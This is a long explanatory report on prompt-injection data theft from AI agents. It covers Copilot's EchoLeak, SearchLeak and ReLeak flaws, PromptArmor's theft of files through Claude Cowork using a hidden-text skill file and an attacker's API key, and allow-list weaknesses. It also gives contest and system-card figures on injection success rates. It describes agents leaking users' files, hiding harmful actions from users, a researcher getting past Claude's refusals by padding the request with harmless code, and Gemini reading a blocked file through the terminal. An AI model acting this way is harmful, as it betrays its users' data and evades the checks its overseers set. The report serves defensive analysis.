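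- Generated documents (CVE-2026-124132). Copilot wrote the information into a link inside a new file and saved the file to OneDrive or SharePoint. Microsoft's background software later opened the link, even if the chat had ended. The researchers reproduced this with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. This exit was new, and it did not depend on the victim's browser.
- The code sandbox (CVE-2026-78501). Copilot ran Python code that sent the information straight to an outside server, although Microsoft's documentation stated that the sandbox blocked outgoing traffic. The exit was new in this series of attacks on Copilot, but it resembles the failure of ChatGPT's supposedly isolated sandbox.

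Cato did not demonstrate the three flaws in combination and knew of no affected customers. It reported them between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft fixed the sandbox flaw on 17 September, the document flaw on 11 November and the image flaw on 15 November. The sandbox flaw has a CVSS score of 8.6. When Cato published, the public catalogue held only reserved numbers for the other two, so outsiders could not yet compare Cato's account with an official record.

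The image flaw is the most awkward for Microsoft because Cato reported it weeks after the SearchLeak patch. That patch may have fixed only the timing of the text wrapper, or only one of several Bing functions. Either way, Copilot could still turn text from a stranger's email into an image address, and Bing would deliver it.

### Microsoft's layers

Microsoft relies on several barriers in sequence. Classifiers screen what goes into the model, and permissions and confidentiality labels limit what Copilot can retrieve. Filters alter the answer, the Content Security Policy restricts what the browser loads, and a sandbox confines code. Microsoft says that Copilot accesses only data the user has permission to view. The attacks are consistent with this, since all of them worked within the victim's permissions. Microsoft's statement about the sandbox was wrong until September 2026.

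Layered defenses are weaker against a patient attacker than a simple calculation suggests. If four barriers each stopped nine attacks in ten, independently, one attack in 10,000 would get through. But Aim Labs worked on the barriers one at a time instead of sending emails at random. It worked on the filter until it found a form of link that passed, then searched the sites permitted by the browser policy for a relay. Once an attacker has found a way through each barrier, the combination may work nearly every time.

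### Separating outside email from internal files

Ravia argues that an email from outside the organisation should not be able to relate to internal data at all. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), an academic case study, proposes two measures towards this. Prompt partitioning keeps trusted and untrusted text apart, and provenance-based access control takes account of where each piece of text came from.

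In a strict version, Copilot would answer the manager's question about delivery terms from internal files alone and handle outside emails in a separate request with no access to those files. This would have stopped EchoLeak even if all the filters had failed, but it would also stop Copilot from comparing a supplier's emailed offer with existing contracts. A milder version would allow the comparison but block outgoing requests once untrusted text entered the context. Microsoft researchers have worked on this kind of information-flow control.

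Checking the sender doesn't always identify outside text. When a colleague forwards a supplier's email, it comes from an internal address, and a supplier's PDF in SharePoint looks like a company file. A label for origin would have to follow the text through every copy, including the summaries Copilot writes.

Separating emails would not have stopped SearchLeak either, because its instructions arrived in the link as if the user had typed them. A much simpler fix is for Copilot to display the prefilled question and wait for the user to submit it. Some users would submit it without reading it, but the attack would no longer run on a single click.

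### Blocking images and tightening the browser policy

If Copilot's chat window had loaded no remote images, the automatic image route in EchoLeak and SearchLeak and the Bing chain in ReLeak would all have failed, whatever the model wrote. The loss to users from blocking these images seems small compared with the number of leaks that have depended on them. An answer about contracts rarely needs a remote image, and charts that Copilot creates can be embedded in the answer as data, without a request to another site.

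The block has to take effect before the browser receives any part of the answer, as SearchLeak's timing error showed. Links need separate treatment because a user can still click one. Showing the user the full address helps only against crude attacks, since an encoded secret looks much like the tracking codes common in ordinary links.

The browser enforces a Content Security Policy whatever the model writes. During SearchLeak, the policy was in force even while the text wrapper was still missing, and the attack succeeded only because the policy permitted Bing. Copilot's 2025 list of permitted sites also included every SharePoint site, even one that an attacker could set up as a Microsoft customer. Microsoft's ownership of a site is therefore a poor test of whether to permit it. The people who maintain the list need to check whether outsiders can publish on the site or read its logs, and whether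 any of its functions fetch other addresses.

The policy also has separate rules for each type of content. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a security researcher's account of another Copilot flaw (CVE-2026-24299), describes an attack that made the browser load a font from the researcher's server. The attack worked because the rule for fonts was looser than the rule for images. A strict policy should therefore block every type of content by default and allow only what the page needs.

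Even a perfect policy covers only the browser. The policy did not apply to the background software that opened links in ReLeak's generated documents or to the code in the sandbox. Blocking leaks through those routes requires controls on outbound traffic on Microsoft's servers, which customers can neither set up nor inspect.

### Permissions and labels

Customers control who can open which files, but People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees* explains that old sharing settings, public links and oversized groups often give employees more access than anyone intended. Michael Bargury, technology chief of the AI security company Zenity, says permission systems relied on friction to deter curious people, whereas agents "don't get frustrated or tired".

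Narrower permissions reduce what an attack can steal, but not its chance of working. Some access also has to remain, because the purchasing manager needs the contracts and every employee needs their own mailbox, which was SearchLeak's main target. Bargury, whose company sells security for AI agents, compares keeping sensitive data away from agents to Whac-a-Mole and recommends detecting and reacting to exposures instead. Organisations can do both. Removing a public link takes minutes and limits the damage from future flaws, including those that no monitoring tool detects.

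Sensitivity labels are tags such as "Confidential" that employees or software attach to files and emails. An organisation can combine them with data loss prevention rules that make Copilot skip labelled items. If the rule works, the text never enters Copilot's context, so an injected instruction cannot make Copilot leak it. However, Copilot cannot help with those items, and the rule does not protect sensitive documents that are unlabelled.

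According to Business of Tech (2026), the rule did not work reliably for about four weeks from 21 January 2026. A coding error let Copilot retrieve labelled emails from users' Sent Items and Drafts folders. No attacker was involved, and the users could already read these emails, so the error did not by itself reveal them to anyone else. However, any injection that worked at the time could have reached text that companies had tried to exclude. VentureBeat explains that security tools raised no alarm because everything happened inside Microsoft's infrastructure, between the search index and the model. Microsoft fixed the error. Customers can check for similar errors by labelling a harmless test email, periodically asking Copilot about it and seeing whether its contents appear in the answer.

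### Whether patching removes the cause

Each patch fixed a vulnerability, and nobody has shown that EchoLeak's original attack chain still works. But in December 2026, as in June 2025, the model could not tell a user's instructions from those in other people's text, which SoylentNews and Infosecurity Magazine both identify as the cause. The Cato researchers concluded that there had been "too little progress".

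That verdict is fair about the routes by which data leaves, though harsher about the model than the evidence supports. No vendor knows how to cure prompt injection, so Microsoft can hardly patch it. But requests relayed through a trusted server are a familiar problem in web security, and Microsoft owns Teams, SharePoint and Bing. After EchoLeak, it could have searched every permitted site for functions that fetch outside addresses, or stopped loading remote images in answers. It may have done some of this, but attackers could still use Bing as a relay for at least another year.

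New features also add ways to leak data faster than reviews remove old ones. Document generation, code execution and Cowork's messages to the user were each useful, but each gave a manipulated model another way to send data out. A fix for the whole class of flaw would therefore have to cover features that do not exist yet. For example, Microsoft could route all traffic that Copilot causes, from the browser and from its own servers, through a single point that allows only listed destinations.

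Until then, customers depend on how quickly Microsoft reacts. Microsoft took about four months from report to completed fix for EchoLeak and about five for Reprompt. It took between 87 and 109 days to fix ReLeak's image flaw, depending on when in Cato's reporting period it learned of the flaw. During that time, customers did not know about these flaws and could not have installed a patch. The main protections they controlled were permissions and labels, which had to be in place beforehand.

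## Claude Cowork and theft through permitted destinations

EchoLeak and SearchLeak needed a trusted Microsoft service to pass on the stolen data. In January 2026, the security company PromptArmor demonstrated a theft without this step. It manipulated Claude Cowork, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, into uploading a user's file to an address that Cowork's network rules permitted and where the attacker had an account. Anthropic later blocked this method in the version of Cowork that PromptArmor had tested.

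### What Cowork does with a folder

Anthropic's launch post, *Cowork* (2026), describes the product as a tool for people who don't write software. The user gives Claude, Anthropic's AI model, access to a folder on their computer. Claude can then read, edit and create files there, for example to turn screenshots into a spreadsheet of expenses. It plans the work and carries out many steps by itself.

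At launch, Cowork ran in a virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer with its own operating system and file system. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that the VM could access only the folder the user chose and a folder of Claude's settings. The user's saved passwords stayed outside the VM.

A proxy checked the destination of each outgoing request against an allow-list and blocked requests to any other destination. Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude* lists the approved domains for Claude's code environment, whose network settings Cowork shares. The list covers Anthropic's own services, the code-sharing site GitHub, and several registries from which programs download software packages. Pluto Security examined the VM's internals on a Mac and found that programs inside it could not look up domain names directly, so the DNS route out of ChatGPT's sandbox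 would not have worked here.

One address on the list was api.anthropic.com, Anthropic's API, the interface through which other software uses Claude. Cowork can't function without it.

### The property folder

PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* appeared two days after Cowork's release. In the demonstration, the user connected a folder of property files, including appraisals and loan estimates, then uploaded a Word document that looked like a "skill", a file Claude follows to do a certain kind of task. People share skills online, so downloading one from a stranger is fairly normal. This one contained instructions in white one-point type on a white background, with the lines squeezed together. PromptArmor points out that the instructions could also have been in an ordinary document or a web page.

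When the user asked Cowork to analyse the property files with the skill, Claude followed the hidden instructions. It ran a command that sent the largest file it could find to Anthropic's Files API, which stores files for later use with Claude. The instructions also supplied the attacker's API key, a secret string that identifies the customer account a request belongs to. The proxy let the request through because the address was permitted, and Anthropic's server stored the file in the attacker's account.

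The file was a loan estimate with financial figures and personal details, including partial US social security numbers. The attacker could open a chat with Claude and ask questions about it. Cowork never asked the user for approval, although Anthropic had promised in its launch post that Claude would ask before "any significant actions".

The Files API accepted up to 30 megabytes at a time. Sending that much through the channel in ChatGPT's sandbox would take about 214,000 DNS lookups at 140 bytes each. An attacker who can upload whole files doesn't need the model to find and condense the valuable passages. Taking the largest file is a crude way to choose what to steal, but the attacker can repeat the attack to get more.

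PromptArmor ran this demonstration on Claude Haiku, which The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* describes as Anthropic's weakest model. PromptArmor also manipulated Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model, in a scenario where a user developing an AI tool uploaded a malicious integration guide. Opus sent customer records to the attacker's account. PromptArmor gives no success rates for either model, so the tests show that both could be manipulated, but not how much harder it was with Opus.

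### A flaw that Anthropic already knew about

The route existed before Cowork. In September 2025, Anthropic gave Claude's chat product a code environment on its servers. The following month, *Claude Pirate*, a post by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on the Embrace The Red blog, showed how to steal data from that environment. Rehberger had looked through the default allow-list, named "Package managers only", and noticed its first entry, api.anthropic.com.

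In his demonstration, a user asked Claude to summarize a malicious document. Claude could search the user's earlier chats, so the document included instructions to save the latest one to a file and upload that file with Rehberger's API key. The user did not have to open anything confidential in the current chat.

The attack worked on Rehberger's first attempt, but afterwards Claude kept refusing, apparently because an API key in plain text looked suspicious. Encoding the key did not reliably prevent the refusals, but mixing the harmful step with plenty of harmless code did, so Claude's caution slowed him down without protecting the data.

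Rehberger reported the flaw on 25 October 2025. The ticket was closed an hour later as a model safety issue and out of scope. On 30 October Anthropic reversed that decision and blamed an error in its process. The classification affects who works on the problem, because a model safety issue calls for more training and a network flaw calls for a change to the sandbox. Rehberger had already proposed a sandbox change that would let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's own account.

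PromptArmor's report came 81 days after his, and data could still be stolen by the same route. By then, Cowork had put folders on people's computers at risk, as well as chats and uploads. The delay is harder to excuse than the original oversight because Anthropic had acknowledged the flaw and still launched a product for non-technical users that contained it.

Anthropic's engineering account, which was online by late May 2026, describes the fix but doesn't date it or name who reported the flaw. A new proxy intercepts traffic to Anthropic's API and passes only requests that carry the session token issued to that VM, so it rejects an attacker's key. It also blocks headers (lines at the start of a web request) that could make Anthropic's server fetch content from elsewhere. Anthropic put the check on the VM's side because its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those sent by any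 other customer's software.

### The controls at the end of 2026

New Cowork tasks on individual plans now run on Anthropic's servers, while tasks that a user started on their own computer before 6 October 2026 continue to run on that computer. Business customers can still use the local VM. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* explains that in a cloud session, all traffic from the sandbox passes through an outside proxy that code in the sandbox cannot reconfigure. The sandbox holds only tokens that expire within hours. Local files reach Claude through the desktop app and are then processed on Anthropic's servers. A company may dislike this for reasons unrelated to prompt injection.

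The overview does not say whether the cloud proxy also rejects other customers' API keys. A company could test this by telling Cowork to upload a harmless file with a key from a second account that the company owns.

Anthropic's API, GitHub and the package registries were still approved domains in November 2026. Network access is off by default for Enterprise customers. Anthropic's help page gives conflicting defaults for the smaller Team plan, off in one passage and access to package managers in another, so owners should check the setting.

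According to Anthropic, the network settings on every plan also do not cover web search, connectors, the Chrome extension or Claude's web fetch tool, which has its own rules. If an administrator switches off network access, the sandbox is cut off, but Cowork can still reach outside services through these tools.

Monitoring of Cowork has improved. According to a June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, Cowork's activity did not appear in audit logs. Business customers can now retrieve sessions through a compliance interface, and those who use the local VM can run their own security software inside it, a feature still in beta. But logs are weak against this kind of theft because, as Anthropic observes, once injected text has steered an agent into leaking data, the log shows only a successful, authorised call.

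### What an allow-list checks

An allow-list normally does not check which function of a permitted host the agent uses or whose account receives the data. Anthropic now regards each entry on the list as a "capability grant", meaning that permission to contact a domain is permission to use everything it offers. Permission to contact Anthropic's own API included permission to store files in any customer's account.

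The same is true of most large websites. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) reviews popular entries. Anyone with a free account can publish a package on npm, the registry for JavaScript software, so a manipulated agent could publish stolen data there. It could also put the data on a public GitHub page. Criminals used trusted sites this way long before AI agents existed, and Rebholz's *PromptFix* cites a project that tracks more than 120 such sites.

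The email assistant Superhuman AI failed for the same reason as Cowork, although its allow-list was in the browser. The list permitted docs.google.com, which also hosts Google Forms. As Willison explains, a form can store answers included in a web address, so the browser delivered the stolen emails by requesting what looked like an image.

In the Salesforce case, which Noma Security published as ForcedLeak in September 2025, the researchers owned the host itself, the expired domain still on the list. Their instructions arrived through Web-to-Lead, which brings enquiries from a company's website into Salesforce. An outsider could type instructions into the enquiry form, and Salesforce's agent would read them when an employee asked about the enquiry. Salesforce, like Superhuman, has since fixed the flaw.

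These cases need different fixes. Checking the account would have stopped the theft from Cowork. It would not have helped Superhuman, because a public form accepts answers without a login, and it would not have helped Salesforce, because a domain's owner can accept any data sent to it.

A default list of permitted destinations can also include unsafe sites. In November 2025, PromptArmor demonstrated data theft from Antigravity, Google's programming tool, whose default list included webhook.site. That site records incoming requests for whoever set up the address. Google listed data theft through Antigravity's browser agent as a known issue that it was working to fix.

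### Better lists and what they cost

A proxy can check a request's host without decrypting the request, because the host name is not encrypted. To check the account, it has to decrypt the request, which requires programs in the sandbox to accept a certificate that the proxy issues in place of the website's. Pluto Security found that Cowork's VM decrypts only requests to api.anthropic.com. It allows requests to GitHub and the package registries based on the host name alone, so Anthropic's fix does not prevent uploads to someone else's GitHub account.

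Covering those sites would require a separate rule for each, stating which credentials belong to the user or the company. Programs that accept only certificates they already know would fail to connect, and a developer could not use Cowork to test software that calls Anthropic's API with a different key. The proxy would also handle more secrets and become more complicated, and Anthropic says its own allow-list proxy was the part that failed, while the standard isolation software in its products proved dependable. The check is still worth these drawbacks for a service that the agent needs and that anyone can open an account with.

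A proxy that decrypts requests can also restrict their method. A GET request retrieves content, while POST and PUT requests usually submit it. Allowing only GET would have blocked the upload in the property case, and would stop an agent from publishing a package on npm. But the agent also couldn't save code to GitHub, submit most web forms, or use services that require POST even for a search. The rule would not have stopped the theft in the Superhuman case, where the emails left in a GET request. It is useful for a package registry, where an attacker can publish but can't read the operator's record of requests. It doesn't prevent theft through a host where outsiders can see or store what arrives. Read-only access to a folder, which Cowork also offers, protects the files from changes but not from theft.

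Shortening the list of permitted destinations blocks whole sites. Analysing loan estimates, for example, doesn't require GitHub or any package registry if the usual software is already installed. Anthropic recommends that cautious organisations start with network access off, then allow package managers, and add other domains only as they need them. With access off, Claude can still build spreadsheets and analyse data, but it can't install a missing package or fetch current figures from inside the sandbox. The restrictions hinder longer research tasks more. Anthropic warns that a Claude product that searches scientific literature will fail to download some full-text articles on networks that allow only listed hosts.

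Ideally, each task would have its own list of permitted destinations. On business plans, however, Cowork's network setting is set at the organisation level and takes effect when a new session starts, so an owner can't easily tailor it to one employee's task. Anthropic says that in the version of Claude for government customers, an empty list still leaves the service's own address reachable, plus one for usage data if the customer has set it. In PromptArmor's demonstration, data left through the service's own address, so a short list does not replace the account check.

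Regular review deals with lists that were once right but no longer are. For each entry, the reviewer should confirm who owns the domain, whether any task still needs it, and whether outsiders can write to it or read what it receives. Software can watch for expiring registrations, which would have caught Salesforce's mistake with little effort. A person has to judge new functions, such as a new upload service on a permitted site. Reviews take staff time and occasionally break a workflow when someone removes an entry that a colleague still uses. A company can review only the lists it controls, and neither Superhuman's customers nor Salesforce's could have edited the browser policy.

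Restricting which files the agent can read limits what an attacker can steal, whichever route they use to send data out. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* suggests a dedicated working folder and advises against giving Claude access to sensitive files such as financial documents. Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices* gives similar advice. Copying the necessary files into a new folder for each task takes a few minutes and leaves duplicates if the user forgets to delete them. Claude also can't find relevant files outside the folder by itself.

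The advice to keep financial documents away from Cowork is less realistic, because a tool for office work is of little use without them. The property folder was already narrow. It held the files the user wanted Claude to analyse, and the attacker took one of them. Narrowing the folder also doesn't protect data from other sources. For example, cloud tasks can draw on what Claude remembers from earlier chats, according to Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*.

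### Watching for suspicious actions

At launch, Anthropic also relied on users to spot prompt injection. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* quotes Anthropic's advice to "monitor Claude for suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". Willison thought it unfair to ask this of people who don't program, and PromptArmor agreed. Anthropic's safety page still gave the advice in November 2026, but by then it also said that users should not expect to check every command and should watch for broader signs, such as Claude opening files or websites they never mentioned.

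The property case would have passed that test. Claude read files that the user had asked it to analyse, and it contacted Anthropic, which it does all the time. The only clue was the API key. To notice it, the user would have had to expand the record of the command and recognise that the key belonged to someone else. A single command completed the upload, so even an expert would probably have noticed too late, and nobody is watching when scheduled tasks run.

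Asking for approval before each command would give the user time to decide, but not necessarily the knowledge. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, were mostly developers, who can read commands, and they approved about 93% of such requests. Most of the requests may have been harmless, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness, but Anthropic found that people paid less attention as the requests piled up.

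Users can also start the theft themselves. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it. The prompt told Claude Code to carry out routine steps, but also to read the employee's cloud login details and send them to an outside server. The employee ran it. When Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, Claude completed the theft 24 times. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic would have stopped the theft, because the instruction came from the user, whose wishes Claude was supposed to follow.

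Ordinary people can defend themselves against these attacks to some extent by declining a stranger's skill file or connecting a smaller folder, so The Decoder is too pessimistic when it argues that they have no defence. Watching Claude work can also help them catch visible mistakes, such as reorganising the wrong folder. To catch a theft like the one PromptArmor demonstrated, however, they would need a plain-language warning, such as one saying that a loan estimate is about to go to somebody else's Anthropic account. Software that can show this warning can also block the upload without asking.

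## Tests of whether more capable models leak less

PromptArmor's tests did not show how much harder it is to manipulate Opus 4.5 than Haiku. Larger tests have measured how often attacks succeed, and their results are relevant to a disagreement about whether document theft will become rarer or more common as models improve.

Some people expect more capable models to leak less because they should be better at recognising instructions that didn't come from the user. If a supplier's offer contains a paragraph asking for competitors' prices, a model is more likely to treat it as suspicious if it can work out what the purchasing manager wants and that companies keep such prices confidential. Developers can also train each new model on the attacks that worked on the previous one.

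The opposing argument is that greater capability can make leaks more likely even if the model is better at refusing injected instructions. People give a more capable agent longer tasks and more accounts, so it reads more text from strangers and can reach more documents. If it does follow an injected instruction, it carries it out competently and may find another way to send the data out when the first fails. Attackers can also use the same models to write injections and look for flaws in the surrounding software.

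Both sides can be right. As a rough model:

expected loss = hostile texts read × chance of following one × damage per success

If a new model follows prompt injections a tenth as often, but its users let it read ten times as many hostile texts, the number of successful attacks stays the same, and each one may do more damage. Nearly all published tests measure only how often a model follows the injections it reads.

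### Two public competitions

Much of the evidence comes from Gray Swan, a security company that pays outsiders to attack AI systems on its website. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long contest in March and April 2025, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and several AI developers sponsored. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated scenarios. They saw each reply immediately and could revise their text, so these were adaptive attacks. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, including some against every model.

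Indirect injections had a success rate of 27.1%, compared with 5.7% for messages typed directly into the chat. For leaks of confidential information, the rates were 29.8% and 7.8%. The contest's organisers calculated these rates per user session. The overall rate per attempt was about 3.4%.

Gray Swan then selected 4,700 strong attacks and ran them against 19 models, some of which had not been in the contest. A single attack per scenario produced a violation in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attacks per scenario, the rate was close to 100% for most models.

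A second contest tested only indirect injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Each participant controlled one piece of text, such as an email or a comment in a file, and had to make the agent take a specified harmful action. In most scenarios the agent also had to hide the action in its final answer, which is often the only part a user reads. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

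Unlike a dishonest supplier, the participants could read the whole conversation before writing the injection and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks that get only one turn.

The headline rates understate the risk of data theft in one respect. They count only attempts in which the assistant both took the harmful action and hid it, but a thief who already has the prices hardly cares whether the assistant mentions it afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it well enough to count in about half of those. Opus 4.5 hid it well enough in only 24% of the cases in which it acted, which implies that it acted in about 2% of attempts, four times its headline rate.

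Capability is only weakly linked to resistance to attack. Within Anthropic's Claude family, the stronger models did better, with Haiku 4.5 failing in 1.3% of attempts, Sonnet 4.5 in 1.0% and Opus 4.5 in 0.5%. Across all 13 models, Dziemian and colleagues found a correlation of −0.31 (p = 0.3) between attack success rates and scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. If no link existed, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong about three times in ten, though 13 models are too few to rule out a moderate link. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2. In the 2025 contest, GPT-4.5 was not correspondingly harder to attack than GPT-4o, although it was much larger and more capable.

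Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its raw capability. If they are right, resistance comes from deliberate work by the developer, not automatically with each new model. That work can produce results quickly. When Gray Swan reran 2,679 successful attacks from the contest, 45% succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because participants had tuned some of those attacks to the older model and none to the newer one.

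Attacks also transfer between models, mostly from more resistant models to less resistant ones. In the rerun, the 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked against every other model, with success rates from 44% to 81%. None of the attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which assistant the purchasing manager uses would therefore do best to develop attacks against the most resistant one.

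### Attacks adapted to a defence

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*, using attacks designed for each one. Some of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden content out of a model. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

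The automated attacks run in a loop. A program proposes a text, tries it on the defended system, scores the result and uses the score to improve the next proposal. In one version, a language model suggests changes to the most promising texts. In another, each round further trains the attacking model to beat that particular defence. The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 human participants.

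Two of the defences show why fixed tests mislead. Spotlighting marks the trusted text with special symbols and tells the model to pay attention to it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to remind the model of it. The attack success rate was as low as 1% against the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for agents, but exceeded 95% for both defences against the adapted search. One text that beat Prompt Sandwiching presented the attacker's steps as something the agent had to complete before it could do the user's task. Repeating the user's request didn't help, because the model was already treating those steps as part of the task.

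Nasr and colleagues' results are worst-case because they assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and some of their methods needed access to a model's internals. They also tested each defence alone, while a commercial product combines several. In practice, a supplier who emails a malicious PDF to a company gets no score back from the company's assistant to help refine the attack.

But the supplier can test many versions of the offer before sending one. Anyone can subscribe to the same assistant, fill a test account with invented contracts and make a thousand attempts. AI agents can do this work, as they did for Cato's researchers in ReLeak. A company that reads about a 1% success rate should therefore first ask whether the attackers in the test could learn from their failures.

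In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) apply the same warning to designs that enforce rules outside the model, which have so far faced few attacks of this kind.

### The developers' own figures in 2026

Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe how they tested it. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 includes two injection tests that Gray Swan built, and the models rank differently on each.

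The first test covers 37 scenarios and uses 1,804 attacks written by participants in Gray Swan's public contests. Gray Swan chose attacks that worked on many models, and these attacks do not adapt to the model being tested. The second test uses Shade, an automated attacker that targets coding agents. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged on newer ones with 200 attempts per scenario. Shade had therefore adapted to the scenarios and the earlier models, but not to the newer models.

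| Model, with step-by-step reasoning on | Contest attacks: chance of a success within 15 attempts | Shade: share of attempts that succeeded | Shade: scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | 9.70% | 31 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | – | 0.3% | 7 of 40 |

Fable 5.1, the strongest model, is also the Claude model most resistant to the contest attacks. In the coding test, however, it was one of the two models that leaked most readily under attack by Shade. Shade succeeded about 30 times as often against it as against Sonnet 5, which belongs to a cheaper and generally less capable line.

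The figures in the table were measured without Anthropic's injection probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. With the probes on, Shade's success rate fell to 2.05% against Fable 5.1 and 0.09% against Sonnet 5. Shade still broke 18 of the 40 scenarios for Fable 5.1.

Gray Swan also tested other companies' models with the contest attacks. Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, with an attack success rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic published this comparison and has an interest in the outcome, though it did not run the test itself. It left out models that participants had attacked in the contests, because attacks tailored to those models make them look worse. That makes the comparison fairer, but the differences between the remaining models still depend on which attacks Gray Swan collected.

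Opus 5's results show how much depends on that collection. In July, the security specialist Bruce Schneier reproduced the results from the model's original card in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026). Attackers had a 2.0% chance of success within 15 attempts. In the Fable 5.1 card, the same model's figure is 4.8%. Between the two cards, Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and Anthropic had changed the set-up so that an older model answers requests that trip its cyber or biology filters. Neither figure is a fixed property of Opus 5.

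The July results also include two generations of OpenAI's models. The attack success rate within 15 attempts was 20.8% for GPT-5.5 and 20.0% for Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6, so the more capable model was barely more resistant. These figures can't be compared directly with the result in OpenAI's own system card for GPT-5.5 because, VentureBeat reports, OpenAI tested only known attacks on connectors and gave a robustness score instead of a success rate. Testing known attacks can confirm that old vulnerabilities remain fixed, but it can't show how the model handles newly written attacks.

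Results for browser agents are also mixed. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and, according to Anthropic, 3.70% against its successor, Opus 5. But the rate was 29.7% for Claude Mythos 5, from Anthropic's most capable line, and 0.93% for Sonnet 5. Safeguards lowered the rate more than the change of generation did, bringing it to 0.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic generated these attacks by testing an older model, Opus 4.7, so an attacker who prepares for the newer model and its safeguards may succeed more often.

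The favourable trend continued with Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's newest Opus model. It did about as well as Opus 5, or better, in every injection test that Anthropic reported in the model's *System Card* (22 September 2026).

### How repeated attempts turn a low rate into a likely theft

An attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt has the same chance p of success, and the attempts are independent, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

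1 − (1 − p)^k

An attacker whose injections succeed 1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. If a better model cuts the success rate to 0.1%, the attacker can get the same chance by sending 1,000 emails instead of 100, which costs almost nothing extra. To keep the chance of a single theft below 1% over 1,000 hostile documents, a model would have to follow fewer than one injection in 100,000, which is far below any of the rates above.

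The formula works reasonably well for a few attempts. In the contest, 0.4% of single attacks on Opus 5 succeeded, so the formula predicts a 5.8% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts. Gray Swan measured 4.8%. The formula can be far off over longer series. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on Opus 4.5 in another Gray Swan test succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%.

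If we assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, we overestimate how many scenarios repeated attacks will break, mainly because scenarios differ. An attack may work half the time against an agent that handles one kind of request and never against another, however often it is repeated. If every Shade attempt against Fable 5.1 had carried a 9.26% chance of success, 200 attempts per scenario would almost certainly have broken all 40, but nine held. For Sonnet 5, the same assumption predicts successes in about 18 scenarios, but Shade succeeded in 7.

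An average is therefore a poor guide to the risk at any particular company. The purchasing manager's way of working may resemble one of the nine scenarios that withstood 200 attempts, or one in which attacks succeeded repeatedly. The average is more useful to an attacker who sends the same offer to thousands of companies.

Another reason attempts aren't independent is that attackers learn from their failures, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. As Anthropic points out about its own tests, failed attempts can also alert the operator, which makes later ones less likely to succeed. In the 2026 contest, neither effect clearly dominated, and successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts.

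When an attacker sends one text to many users of the same model, it may work in thousands of mailboxes or fail in nearly all of them, because the model has the same weakness everywhere. The average number of thefts can be the same as with independent attempts, but more of them happen at once.

### Skill at getting around a restriction

Injection tests mostly record whether a model starts to obey an injected instruction, and seldom show what a capable model does when a safeguard blocks it. PromptArmor's November 2025 demonstration against Antigravity, Google's programming tool, is an early example of a model bypassing a safeguard. An injected instruction called for credentials stored in a file that Antigravity's settings kept Google's Gemini model from opening. When the file-reading tool blocked access, Gemini printed the file with an ordinary terminal command.

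The setting had restricted one tool, but the agent could still access the file with another. A less capable model might have reported the refusal and stopped. Persistence makes an agent useful for programming, where the first approach often fails, but here it helped the attacker.

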